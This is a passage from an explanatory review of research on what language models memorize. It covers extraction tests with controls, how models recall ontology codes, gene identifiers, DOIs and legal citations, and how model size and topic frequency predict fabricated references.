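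A matched comparison also works for prompts that contain the answer, which the 2020 extraction study had to exclude. Cooper and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B, an open model from 2025, to repeat passages word for word. It correctly repeated 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of newer ones. The rates are nearly the same, so the test provides no evidence of memorization.

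In their main experiment, Cooper and colleagues gave the base version of the model 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and checked whether it continued them exactly. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ends. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced the next ten tokens of 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls. The control rate is the test's false-positive floor, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were not evidence of memorization.

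| OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia | Next 10 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Floor as a share of apparent extractions | 24% | about 5% |
| Probability needed for a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that probability, minus false positives | 1.06% | 2.64% |

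The model reproduced far fewer 50-token continuations than ten-token ones, but the longer continuations provide better evidence of memorization. Unseen text is often so predictable over ten tokens that a training passage stands out only if the model gives its continuation a probability above 0.95. Over 50 tokens, a probability of about one in 100,000 is enough, and the test detects memorization in more passages.

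Many identifiers are about ten tokens long, so the result is a reason not to treat every correct one as memorized. But the 24% figure doesn't apply to them, because ten tokens of an encyclopedia article often follow from the preceding sentence, whereas the digits of an ontology code don't follow from anything. The floor should be much lower than 1.84% for arbitrary identifiers and could be much higher for URLs that repeat a page title. Determining the floor for an identifier requires a comparison with others of the same kind.

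Suitable controls can be hard to find. New ontology codes often continue the existing numbering, so a code issued after a model's training may begin with digits that the model has rarely seen in that position. Such controls would score too low, so the test would indicate memorization too often. The exposure measure from *The Secret Sharer* avoids this problem because its controls are numbers that the researchers could have planted in the training data but did not.

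Controls that contain training text cause the opposite error, making memorization look rarer than it is. Cooper and colleagues found older text in 12 of their 5,000 controls. Removing them raised the estimated memorization of 50-token continuations from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting. They object to Liu and colleagues' experiment on similar grounds, arguing that a passage with near-duplicates in the training data isn't really unseen, so completing it can still reflect memorization. Liu and colleagues found the near-duplicates themselves, so the disagreement is mainly about definitions. For identifiers, it makes sense to ignore small differences in the surrounding text but not in the identifier itself.

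### Memorized strings that never appear

Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, on four books from its training data. They paired each with a newer book by the same author, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. For every 50-token stretch of both books, they calculated the probability that the model would write it after the preceding 50 tokens. They then removed quotations of older texts from the newer book and used the highest probability among its remaining stretches as the threshold for memorization. This method doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate, because it compares two particular books rather than a random sample.

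The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A probability of 10⁻²⁷ for 50 tokens averages about 0.29 per token, which is higher than the model's average on any passage of the author's unseen prose. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, a thriller that was also in its training data.

A string can therefore show clear signs of memorization yet never appear in practice. If its probability is 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. At a probability of 10⁻²⁷, it would take a million times longer. With 100,000 attempts, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be extracted word for word.

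Identifiers are shorter, so the numbers are less extreme, but the same gap can occur. In a hypothetical case, a model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the correct seven-digit code for a symptom, and about 1 in 10 million to comparable codes it never saw. The correct code is then 10,000 times more probable than prediction alone would make it, which is strong evidence of memorization. A single sampled answer will still be wrong 999 times out of 1,000.

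Cooper and colleagues propose calling a string extractably memorized only if it passes the matched comparison and the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. They use 100,000 attempts as an example for books, but a person who needs a DOI usually asks the model only once.

### A test within a single model

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, offer a cheaper test that needs neither retrained models nor unseen controls. They compare the probability of a string *s* after its original preceding text *p* with its average probability after unrelated text. They count the string as memorized if

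P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition requires the model to have a reasonable chance of producing the string. The second compares that probability with P(s), estimated by averaging the probability of *s* after 5,000 random passages from the training data. A model may well continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", but that name is fairly likely in many other places too, so the ratio is low. In one test, a sentence ending in "Saginaw Bay" had a ratio of 2.9, while a passage ending in the product name "Corsair Gold AX850" had a ratio of 1,560.

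Tiwari and colleagues checked the metric against counterfactual memorization by training 124-million-parameter models with and without each of 50 passages. The two measures correlated at 0.71, which is high enough for a rough ranking but too low for one to replace the other. They then applied the metric to OPT and Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. With the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the strings that earlier methods would classify as memorized failed the test. Four-token names of people, places and organizations failed most often. Even among passages that occur only once in the training data, about 40% of the apparently memorized ones failed.

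These percentages depend on the cutoff *n*, which Tiwari and colleagues set separately for each model using strings known to be easy to predict. Unlike the conformal test, this method doesn't guarantee a particular false-positive rate. They also tested only base models, because text from the original training data may not be a fair sample of the prompts a chat model is meant to handle.

For the famous DOI, the metric works better than leaving out one document. If the model gives the DOI a probability of 0.99 after the paper's title and one in a million after unrelated text, the ratio is 990,000, however many copies the training data contains. But the encyclopedia URL that repeats its page title would have a similar ratio, even though the model can work out the URL from the title. If its probability is 0.95 after the title and one in a million elsewhere, the ratio is 950,000. To tell the two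 apart, a researcher would still have to test the model on titles of pages it has never seen.

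## Arbitrary and meaningful identifiers

Codes from biomedical ontologies make it easier to tell memorization from prediction. The Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do and where in the cell they do it, gives kidney development the code GO:0001822 and kidney morphogenesis the code GO:0060993. The digits are arbitrary, so a model that gets such codes right more often than chance must have encountered the names and codes together.

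A model that knew every valid Gene Ontology code, but not which term each one belongs to, would get only about one of the roughly 43,000 terms right by picking at random. However, related terms often have consecutive codes, as ataxia and hypotonia do. A model that knows the neighboring codes has fewer options to choose from, so a few correct answers may be lucky guesses in the right range.

### Four ontologies and four models

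In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024), Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues gave four models the names of terms and asked for their codes. They tested every term in the Gene Ontology and in Uberon, an anatomy ontology. They also tested ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which has shorter codes, and a sample of items from Wikidata, a general knowledge base. The GPT models were June 2023 versions, and the temperature was zero.

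| Terms tested | Pythia-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 (11,494) | 0.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% | 37.5% |
| Gene Ontology (42,854) | 0.7% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| Uberon (15,543) | 0% | 0.03% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Wikidata (30,000) | 0% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

These scores are low but far above chance. Even Pythia's 0.7% comes to nearly 290 correct Gene Ontology codes. Its score of zero on Uberon makes sense because 15,494 of the 15,543 Uberon codes don't occur in PubMed, a major source of biomedical text in Pythia's training data.

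ICD-10 codes are less arbitrary than the others, which probably raised the scores on them. The first letter and digits identify a disease's chapter and category, so all codes for type 2 diabetes begin with E11. A model that has learned the category code only has to produce the remaining digits.

To estimate how often each term's name and code appeared together in the models' training data, Bombieri and colleagues searched Google for pages that contain both. They sorted the terms into 50 groups by the number of pages and compared this ranking with the accuracy in each group. For GPT-4, the rank correlation was 0.98 on the Gene Ontology and 0.92 on ICD-10. In some of the groups with the most pages, GPT-4 got every Gene Ontology code right.

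Search results are only a stand-in for training data that OpenAI and Google keep secret. Pythia's training data is known to include PubMed, so the researchers also counted the pages on PubMed alone, and that count had a correlation of 0.87 with Pythia's accuracy.

### Real codes for the wrong terms

Only 7.6% of GPT-4's wrong answers on the Gene Ontology were invented codes. The rest were real codes that belonged to other terms. Random digits would have produced a very different result, because seven digits allow ten million codes and the ontology uses about 0.4% of them. GPT-4 had evidently learned many valid codes without learning which terms they belong to. (The codes in use cluster in certain ranges, so a guess in one of those ranges hits a real code more often than 0.4% suggests.)

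This makes the errors hard to catch. A program that checks whether a code exists would catch about one in 13 of GPT-4's wrong answers on the Gene Ontology. It would catch more on ICD-10, where 30% of the wrong answers were invented codes. ICD-10's partly regular structure may lead a model to put together codes that look right, but Bombieri and colleagues didn't test this.

The models also gave the same code for many different terms. GPT-4 used 12,308 different codes for the 42,854 Gene Ontology terms, and Pythia used only 30 for all of Uberon. On the Gene Ontology, the codes that Pythia, Gemini and GPT-3.5 repeated most often tended to belong to terms that are common on the web. GPT-4 showed no such tendency.

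GPT-4's wrong codes often belonged to other terms with similar names. Bombieri and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of words two names share by the number of distinct words across both names. "Heart valve morphogenesis" and "heart trabecula morphogenesis" share two of four distinct words, so they score 0.5. On the Gene Ontology, GPT-4's errors averaged 0.34 and Pythia's 0.15. Many names in this ontology share words such as "regulation", so even codes for unrelated terms would average above zero. But the gap between the models suggests that GPT-4 had learned roughly which terms many of the codes belong to.

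### Stable answers are more often right

Bombieri and colleagues also tested whether a model's answer is more likely to be right if it stays the same when the question is repeated. They chose 20 random terms from each of the 50 groups and put them to GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pythia in three ways:

- ten times with the same prompt at a temperature of zero
- once at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1
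- once in each of five languages, with the term itself left in English

They scored the stability of the answers as

stability = 1 − (U − 1) / (M − 1)

where *M* is the number of times they asked and *U* is the number of different answers. A model that gives three different codes at 11 temperatures scores 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

Repeating the prompt at zero temperature did not help predict accuracy, because the models usually gave the same answer each time whether it was right or wrong. Changing the temperature was much more informative, because sampled answers vary more when hundreds of codes share the probability than when one code has nearly all of it. For GPT-3.5 on the Gene Ontology, the correlation between a group's stability and its accuracy was 0.95 when the temperature changed and 0.85 when the language changed. The correlations were lower for the other two models, down to 0.54 for Gemini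 on ICD-10 when the language changed.

These correlations compare averages for groups of terms, so they don't measure how likely any single stable answer is to be right. A model can also be consistently wrong, for example if it strongly associates a term with a neighboring term's code. GPT-3.5 never produced the correct code for the rarest Gene Ontology terms, at any temperature or in any language.

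### How often the name appears and how often the code appears

The name of a disease sign can be common in text even when its code is rare. *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs* (Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2024) therefore counted names and codes separately in PubMed Central. GPT-4 gave the right code for 8% of 18,800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology. Its accuracy correlated at 0.33 with the frequency of the code and only 0.03 with the frequency of the name.

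The correlation of 0.33 is much lower than the values over 0.9 that Bombieri and colleagues found, mainly because they averaged over groups, which hides the differences between individual terms. Frequency still made a large difference, as GPT-4 was right on 57% of the 462 terms with the most frequent codes and on 7% of the others.

*Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) extended this to GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It compared the phenotype ontology with the part of the Gene Ontology that names cell components.

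| | Phenotype terms | Cell components |
|---|---|---|
| Number of terms | 18,988 | 4,023 |
| Average occurrences of the name | 30,903 | 3,962 |
| Average occurrences of the code | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o, correct codes | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, correct codes | 9.3% | 16.7% |

The phenotype names appear about eight times as often as the names of cell components, but the phenotype codes appear only a ninth as often as the cell component codes, and both models got about half as many of them right. A model can learn a great deal about ataxia from thousands of articles that never include its code, HP:0001251. A few very common words inflate the average for names, but this doesn't change the comparison much, since the correlations for individual terms show the same pattern.

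Database curators also use these codes to record which signs go with which disease or where in the cell a protein is found. About 40% of the phenotype terms have never been used for this, and the models gave the right code for only 0.3% of them. GPT-4o scored 8.8% overall, which implies that it got roughly 15% of the other terms right. For cell components, 54% of the terms were unused, and the models got 0.4% of these right.

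Hier and colleagues then used nine features of each term to predict whether a model would get its code right. The number of database records and the frequency of the code were among the strongest predictors, while the length of the name and the term's place in the hierarchy added little. The prediction ranked a phenotype term that GPT-4o got right above one that it got wrong about 95% of the time.

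### The leading-zero effect

One strong but unexpected predictor was whether a phenotype code begins with three zeros, as HP:0001251 does. Both models did better on these codes, even after the analysis accounted for the other eight features. About a third of the phenotype codes have this form. Hier and colleagues suggest that the models' tokenizers may split such codes into predictable pieces. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both split numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 0001251 becomes `000`, `125` and `1`, and the first token is the same for thousands of codes.

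Tokenization can't be the whole explanation, because Gene Ontology codes also have seven digits and the effect there was negligible. The distribution of the phenotype codes may matter more. About 6,500 of them begin with `000`, so a model that has written those digits has only four left to get right. These codes fill nearly two thirds of the 10,000 possible codes in that range, while the other 12,500 are scattered over almost ten million.

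This range also includes many of the ontology's older and more basic terms, which have had more time to appear in web pages and other sources that a count of PubMed Central articles misses. That count averages 1.1 occurrences per code, so it is too coarse to rule out differences in exposure.

### Newer models

The models in these tests all date from 2024 or earlier. In *Extraction of Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) Concepts from Clinical Notes* (May 2026), Larsen, Campbell and colleagues tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read four invented clinical notes and listed the patient's signs with their HPO codes. Without a lookup tool, they gave correctly identified signs a wrong or nonexistent code an average of 40.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19.2% of the time, and 0.04% when it could search the ontology.

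These results look far better than GPT-4o's 8.8%, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Doctors' notes mostly mention common signs, whereas the earlier tests covered the entire ontology, including thousands of terms that nobody uses. Late-2025 models still often got phenotype codes wrong from memory.

### One gene, two identifiers

Human genes allow a comparison in which the item stays the same and only the identifier changes. The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) gives every gene a name, a symbol and a number. Tumor protein p53, for example, has the meaningful symbol TP53 and the arbitrary number HGNC:11998.

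In the preprint of *From Memorization to Generalization*, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) found that GPT-4o gave the right gene symbol for 95.3% of protein names but the right code for only 8.8% of phenotype terms. For the journal version, Pericharla and colleagues (2026) replaced the protein names with official gene names, added HGNC numbers and tested every task in both directions.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
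|---|---|---|---|
| Gene name to symbol | 79.5% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| Symbol to gene name | 45.8% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Gene name to HGNC number | 0% | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| HGNC number to gene name | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Gene Ontology term to code | 1.0% | 13.5% | 33.3% |
| Gene Ontology code to term | 0.2% | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Phenotype term to code | 0.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Phenotype code to term | 0% | 0% | 0% |

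GPT-4o's 33.3% on the Gene Ontology is much higher than the 17.8% that Hier and colleagues report. Different samples probably explain most of the gap, since the journal version drew terms from all three branches of the ontology and left out unused codes.

For the same genes, GPT-4o got 98.7% of the symbols and 8.5% of the numbers right. The symbols are also far more common than the numbers, so their meaning may not explain the whole gap. Scientists use TP53 as a word in ordinary sentences, but almost nobody writes HGNC:11998. In PubMed Central, the symbols in the test appeared 9,309 times on average and the numbers once.

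The earlier study by Do and colleagues has the same limitation. GPT-4 gave the right symbol for 95% of protein names and the right accession number, an arbitrary code from a protein database, for 46%. The symbols were about 400 times as frequent as the accession numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on the symbols didn't depend on their frequency, but even the rarest groups of symbols averaged more than 100 occurrences, so the study provides little evidence about meaningful identifiers that a model has hardly ever seen.

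### From the code back to the name

The models did worse in the reverse direction on every task where they scored above zero. Pericharla and colleagues attribute this to biomedical text usually giving the name before the code, so a model gets more practice at predicting the code from the name. Earlier research had found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to answer questions about B, which researchers call the reversal curse.

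The scoring may also have played a part, because only the exact official name counted as correct. A model that identified the right item but answered with a common synonym would have been marked wrong.

A task with short answers avoids this problem. *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring* (Shang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on giving the symbols of genes identified only by their codes in Ensembl, a genome database. Without web access, the model answered wrongly 99% of the time. It can easily produce a gene's symbol from the gene's name, but an Ensembl code gives no clue to the name.

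The opposite conversion, from gene symbol to code, was nearly as hard. In January 2025 Forero gave six free chatbots, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a list of human gene symbols and asked for the Ensembl codes. *Multiple Confabulations Found in Bioinformatics Tasks* (2026) reports that they answered 5% correctly on average. Most of the wrong codes belonged to other genes. For example, Gemini gave the code of HNRNPD for the gene ACAT1.

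### What fine-tuning taught a small model

If meaningful identifiers follow patterns, training a model on some of them should improve its performance on others. Pericharla and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each task and direction. They trained each copy on 600 pairs, with five wordings of the question per pair, and made 20 passes through the data, so each pair appeared 100 times. They then tested each copy on the same pairs and on 600 withheld pairs.

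| Task | Trained pairs: newly right | Withheld pairs: newly right | Withheld pairs: newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene name to symbol | 19.5% | 8.2% | 4.3% |
| Symbol to gene name | 50.5% | 24.7% | 3.7% |
| Gene Ontology term to code | 42.8% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Phenotype term to code | 20.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Gene name to HGNC number | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0% |

Only the tasks with gene symbols showed a clear improvement on withheld pairs. The net gain was 3.9 percentage points from name to symbol, where the model had little room to improve, and 21 points from symbol to name. For Gene Ontology codes, the small gains and losses canceled out. One would expect this if the digits can only be memorized, since learning one code gives almost no help in predicting another.

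The improvement doesn't prove that the model learned to derive symbols from names. The pairs withheld from fine-tuning were almost certainly in the model's earlier training data, because gene symbols are so common in the scientific literature. Fine-tuning may have helped the model retrieve pairs it had already learned, an explanation that Pericharla and colleagues also consider. A stricter test would use invented genes or genes whose names didn't exist when the model was trained.

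The researchers also compared the vectors that the untuned model computes for names and identifiers. Gene names were more similar to their own symbols than to other symbols, while arbitrary codes showed no such match. But the difference was small. In the preprint, the average similarity was 0.54 for matching pairs and 0.48 for the rest, out of a maximum of 1. Shared letters could explain some of that difference.

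Fine-tuning worked better on codes that were more common in the literature. The phenotype codes the model learned had appeared an average of 2.5 times in PubMed Central, compared with 0.6 times for those it still got wrong. For the Gene Ontology, the averages were 15.0 and 3.1. Fine-tuning repeated every pair 100 times, so earlier exposure had probably left traces that were too weak to produce a correct answer but made the code easier to learn.

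The size of the gains depends heavily on the experiment. In the preprint, Pericharla and colleagues trained on 200 pairs per task and used only cell components from the Gene Ontology. The model learned 77% of the trained Gene Ontology codes and 2.5% of the phenotype codes, compared with 42.8% and 20.7% in the journal version. In both versions, it improved noticeably on withheld pairs only when they involved gene symbols. Neither version tested larger models or other training settings, so the percentages are a poor guide to what fine-tuning can achieve.

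### URLs, DOIs and case citations

None of these studies tested URLs, DOIs or case citations. Applying their results to them is an inference, and it is stronger for individual parts of an identifier than for the whole string.

| Part | How it relates to the item | What a model probably needs to get it right |
|---|---|---|
| Site name in a URL | Often meaningful | Exposure to other pages of the site |
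| Title words in a URL path | Meaningful, with several plausible versions | The title and the site's usual style, plus some luck |
| Article number in a URL | Arbitrary | Exposure to this address |
| DOI prefix and journal number | Arbitrary, but shared by many articles | Exposure to other DOIs from the journal |
| Item number in a DOI | Arbitrary | Exposure to this DOI |
| Reporter in a case citation | Follows from the court and period | Knowledge of the court and date |
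| Volume in a case citation | Partly follows from the date | Exposure to this citation or to cases decided about the same time |
| First page in a case citation | Arbitrary | Exposure to this citation |

A DOI prefix is as arbitrary as an ontology code, but a model can learn it from other articles. How reliably the model produces each part of an identifier depends on how often it has seen that part together with something the question mentions, such as the journal or the article's title.

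The extraction experiments with GPT-2 offer some direct support for this division, since the smaller versions completed several Reddit links only when the prompt included the arbitrary six-character code.

Models do well with gene symbols, but they are probably worse at writing meaningful URL paths. A gene has one official symbol, which thousands of articles may repeat, whereas a web page's address may appear on only a few other pages. A page's title also allows several sensible paths, so a model could write a sensible path for every page on a site and still get many of the addresses wrong.

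The difference between name frequency and identifier frequency should also matter for references. Authors often discuss a well-known paper by its title or its authors' names without giving the DOI, so a model has seen the DOI alongside them less often than the paper's fame suggests. Lawyers, by contrast, usually put the full citation directly after a case's name when they first mention it. A model should therefore recall the citation of a well-known case more reliably than the DOI of an equally well-known paper. Testing this would require counting how often each name and identifier occur together, as Bombieri and colleagues did for ontology codes.

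## How repetition and model size set the limit of exact recall

In the ontology tests, models got common codes right far more often than rare ones, and larger models did better than smaller ones. References to academic papers allow a closer look at both effects, because a paper's citation count roughly indicates how often its details appear in training data. The evidence suggests that recall usually fails because an identifier appeared too few times in training for a model of that size, and rarely because the model lacked room to store it.

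### One hundred references from GPT-4.1

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, for five recent papers on each of twenty topics in computer science. The model had no search tool and had to give each paper's authors, year, title, journal, volume, issue and pages, but no DOI. Niimi checked all 100 references on Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 described papers that don't exist.

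For the real papers, Niimi turned the model's reference and the true one into vectors and measured their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. Niimi then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and fitted an S-shaped curve, where *c* is the number of citations:

similarity = 1 / (1 + exp(2.360 − 0.523 ln c))

The curve reaches its midpoint at ln c = 4.51, or about 90 citations. Niimi interprets this as where the model starts to shift from making up details to recalling them. Niimi also reports a second threshold of 1,248 citations, above which the model reproduces references almost word for word. This threshold is the lowest citation count in a cluster of references with scores close to 1. It doesn't come from the curve, which gives a paper with 1,248 citations a score of only 0.80.

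A high similarity score doesn't make a reference correct. One of the references scored 0.914 even though its title, year, volume, issue and pages were all wrong. The published averages allow a stricter test. Niimi gave each reference 2 points if it was completely correct, 1 if it had errors and 0 if the paper didn't exist, then split the references at the median of 818 citations. The averages were 1.245 above the median and 0.725 below it, which fits groups of 49 and 51. Every paper with more than 818 citations must exist, so the rest follows by arithmetic:

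| | More than 818 citations | Fewer citations or no such paper |
|---|---|---|
| Completely correct | 12 | 3 |
| Real paper, some details wrong | 37 | 31 |
| Invented | 0 | 17 |

Even for well-cited papers, GPT-4.1 got every detail of the reference right only about a quarter of the time. Citation counts predict whether the paper exists much better than they predict whether the whole reference is correct.

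The sample also included only papers that the model named. It is unlikely to name a little-cited paper it has no memory of, so a random sample of such papers would probably have given worse results. Citation count is also only a proxy for redundancy. Niimi collected the counts in October 2025, but the model's knowledge cutoff was June 2024, so some of the citations came too late to affect its training.

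### Titles, page numbers and years

Niimi also checked seven details in each of the 68 partly wrong references and measured how strongly each detail's accuracy was related to the logarithm of the citation count.

| Detail | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 |
| Co-authors | 0.57 |
| First author | 0.50 |
| Journal | 0.37 |
| Pages | 0.31 |
| Volume | 0.25 |
| Year | 0.04 |

Accuracy on titles and first authors started to improve at fairly low citation counts. The model rarely got co-authors and journals right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and it was unreliable on volumes and pages even for heavily cited ones. Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and first authors in all kinds of text, while the other details mostly appear in reference lists. The explanation for those other details should also apply to the item number in a DOI.

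Niimi's experiment doesn't support the conclusion that publication years remain "essentially unlearned" and that the model instead guesses a plausible year for the topic. The prompt asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. The paper's table of errors shows four references with wrong years. The model wrote 2023 for all four, but the true years were 2020, 2020, 2021 and 2022.

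The required format also put the year before the title, so the model had to write the year after writing only the authors' names. A wrong year could then cause further errors. In all four references, the wrong volume number belongs to a 2023 volume of the journal or conference series the model named, so the prompt may have made the model look worse on volumes as well.

The correlation is weak evidence. A value near zero means accuracy on years didn't rise with citations, but accuracy could have been high or low throughout. The analysis also leaves out the 15 completely correct references, which all have the right year. Niimi's *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), an earlier account of the same experiment, lists the year among the details the model tended to reproduce exactly.

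In *Do large language models know basic facts about journal articles?*, Thelwall (2026) gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021, and it usually got the year wrong. Small models evidently don't know the year of most articles. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash got 98.7% of the years right for highly cited papers. These models could search the web, so it is still unclear whether large models memorize the years of well-known papers.

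### Well-known papers and well-known cases

In Thelwall's test, the researcher chose the articles, which avoids one weakness of Niimi's test. ChatGPT 4o-mini rarely identified the journal that published them. GPT-4.1, the model that Niimi tested, named the right journal for only a small majority of the most cited papers of 2021, even when given the title and abstract.

Recent papers are harder for models to cite correctly than older ones. In *GhostCite* (2026), the share of invented references rose from 27.61% for those dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. Researchers have had less time to cite new papers, and a model can't know a paper published after its training. The references that the models repeated most often were to famous papers such as U-Net, a standard work in computer vision. In *Remembering unequally* (2026), three open models likewise listed the co-authors of highly cited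 researchers more accurately than those of other researchers.

Newer models have scored higher than GPT-4.1's 15%, but their prompt asked for "famous" articles instead of recent ones, which by itself should raise the scores. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, collected 500 references each from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash without search, half of them with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. In that half, GPT-5.2 got 56% completely right and invented 8%, and Gemini got 63% completely right and invented 6%.

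Even when models can search, they cite famous papers more accurately. Rao and Callison-Burch asked for references to 931 papers, and the models gave the right DOI for 90.0% of the highly cited ones, 73.0% of the little-cited ones and 52.2% of the newest. Part of this gap may be because famous papers are also easier to find online. The clearest sign of memory comes from 49 papers that GPT-5 didn't look up. It got 85.1% of their details right, but 48 of them were highly cited, and GPT-5 itself chose when to skip the search.

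The main evidence on court cases comes from an older study, Dahl and colleagues' *Large Legal Fictions* (2024). It tested chatbots on questions about US federal cases, such as whether a case exists, which court decided it and what its citation is. Across all the questions, the rate of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did better on Supreme Court cases than on lower-court cases, and better on prominent cases than on obscure ones. According to *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025), the models could often say whether a case existed but began to fail when asked for its court, citation or author.

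These rates no longer describe current models. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) says that models have improved greatly since then, though prominent law firms were still filing hallucinated material in April 2026. Newer benchmarks measure somewhat different skills. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), a model is given a lawyer's question and has to choose the right cases as well as recall their citations, which are checked against those in a real judicial opinion.

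*CLaw* (2025) comes closer to a test of recall, using Chinese statutes. The best model, Doubao-1.5-Pro, identified the right article 58.8% of the time, and the models did worse on paragraphs and subparagraphs. Chinese models took the top four places, probably because they had seen more Chinese legal text. But exposure to the language can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-V3 scored 56.1% and Qwen-2.5-Max only 24.1%, though both are Chinese models.

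### A formula for model size and topic

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of model size and of topic together. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and checked the resulting 8,913 references with an automated tool. For their main analysis they used 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The average quality of a model's references on a topic followed a logistic function:

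quality = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a large bibliographic database. (With the full number of parameters instead of billions, every model would score almost 1 on every topic.)

Climate change has about 1.2 million works, so log₁₀ S is 6.09. For a model with 8 billion parameters, z = 1.34 + 2.80 − 5.19 = −1.05, which gives a quality of 0.26. With 405 billion parameters, z rises to 1.47 and the quality to 0.81. The rarest topic in the study, school dropout prevention in rural areas, has 32 works.

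| Predicted quality | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change (1.2 million works) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

In this formula, a model with ten times as many parameters does equally well on a topic with about 1/1,600 as many works. Repetition could still matter a lot. *S* measures how much people have written about a subject, and a topic with more works also has more different papers, so *S* is a poor guide to how often any one reference appears.

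The quality score combines the accuracy of a reference's details with the paper's relevance to the topic, so a quality of 0.81 doesn't mean that 81% of the references are correct. Correct details raise a reference's score, contradicted ones lower it, and missing ones have no effect. A relevant reference with a wrong DOI but otherwise correct details scores 0.5, while the same reference scores 1 if the model leaves the DOI out. The formula therefore predicts how well a model describes papers, and its predictions for DOIs alone would probably be lower.

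The smallest models recalled almost nothing and filled in templates instead. The tool could verify only 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B wrote. Eight of its nine references on political science topics were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

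Larger models recalled more references, including less famous ones. The tool fully verified 30% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 63% from the 70-billion version and 72% from the 405-billion version. Among the real papers they cited, the median citation count fell from 2,419 for the smallest model to 806 for the largest. This comparison of models on individual papers, instead of whole topics, supports the idea that a larger model needs less repetition.

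Size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in quality. Differences in training probably explain much of the rest, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 and Qwen3 8B only 0.05, although they are the same size. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) also found large differences between ten models given identical prompts. GPT-5-mini invented 11.4% of its references and Claude Haiku 4.5 56.8%, although both are among their makers' smaller models.

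The study by Smith and colleagues is correlational. Newer and larger models may also have better training data, and nobody varied the number of works on a topic while keeping everything else the same. The formula is unreliable far outside the range of the data. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach a quality of 0.90 on the topic with 32 works, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. The largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.43 on that topic and 0.90 on climate change.

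The lead author, Matthew Smith, co-founded SourceVerify, the company behind the checking tool, so he has a financial interest in its reputation. The other four authors compared the tool with human judgments, excluding his ratings, and found 94.4% agreement. In their sample, the tool never accepted an invented reference, and all 17 of its errors were real papers it failed to confirm. The team has released the reference data for the open models so others can repeat the analysis.

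### Capacity and exposure

A model could fail to recall an identifier because it has no room left to store it, or because it has seen the identifier too rarely to learn it. Researchers measure storage capacity in bits. One bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice, so picking one of *n* equally likely items takes log₂ n bits.

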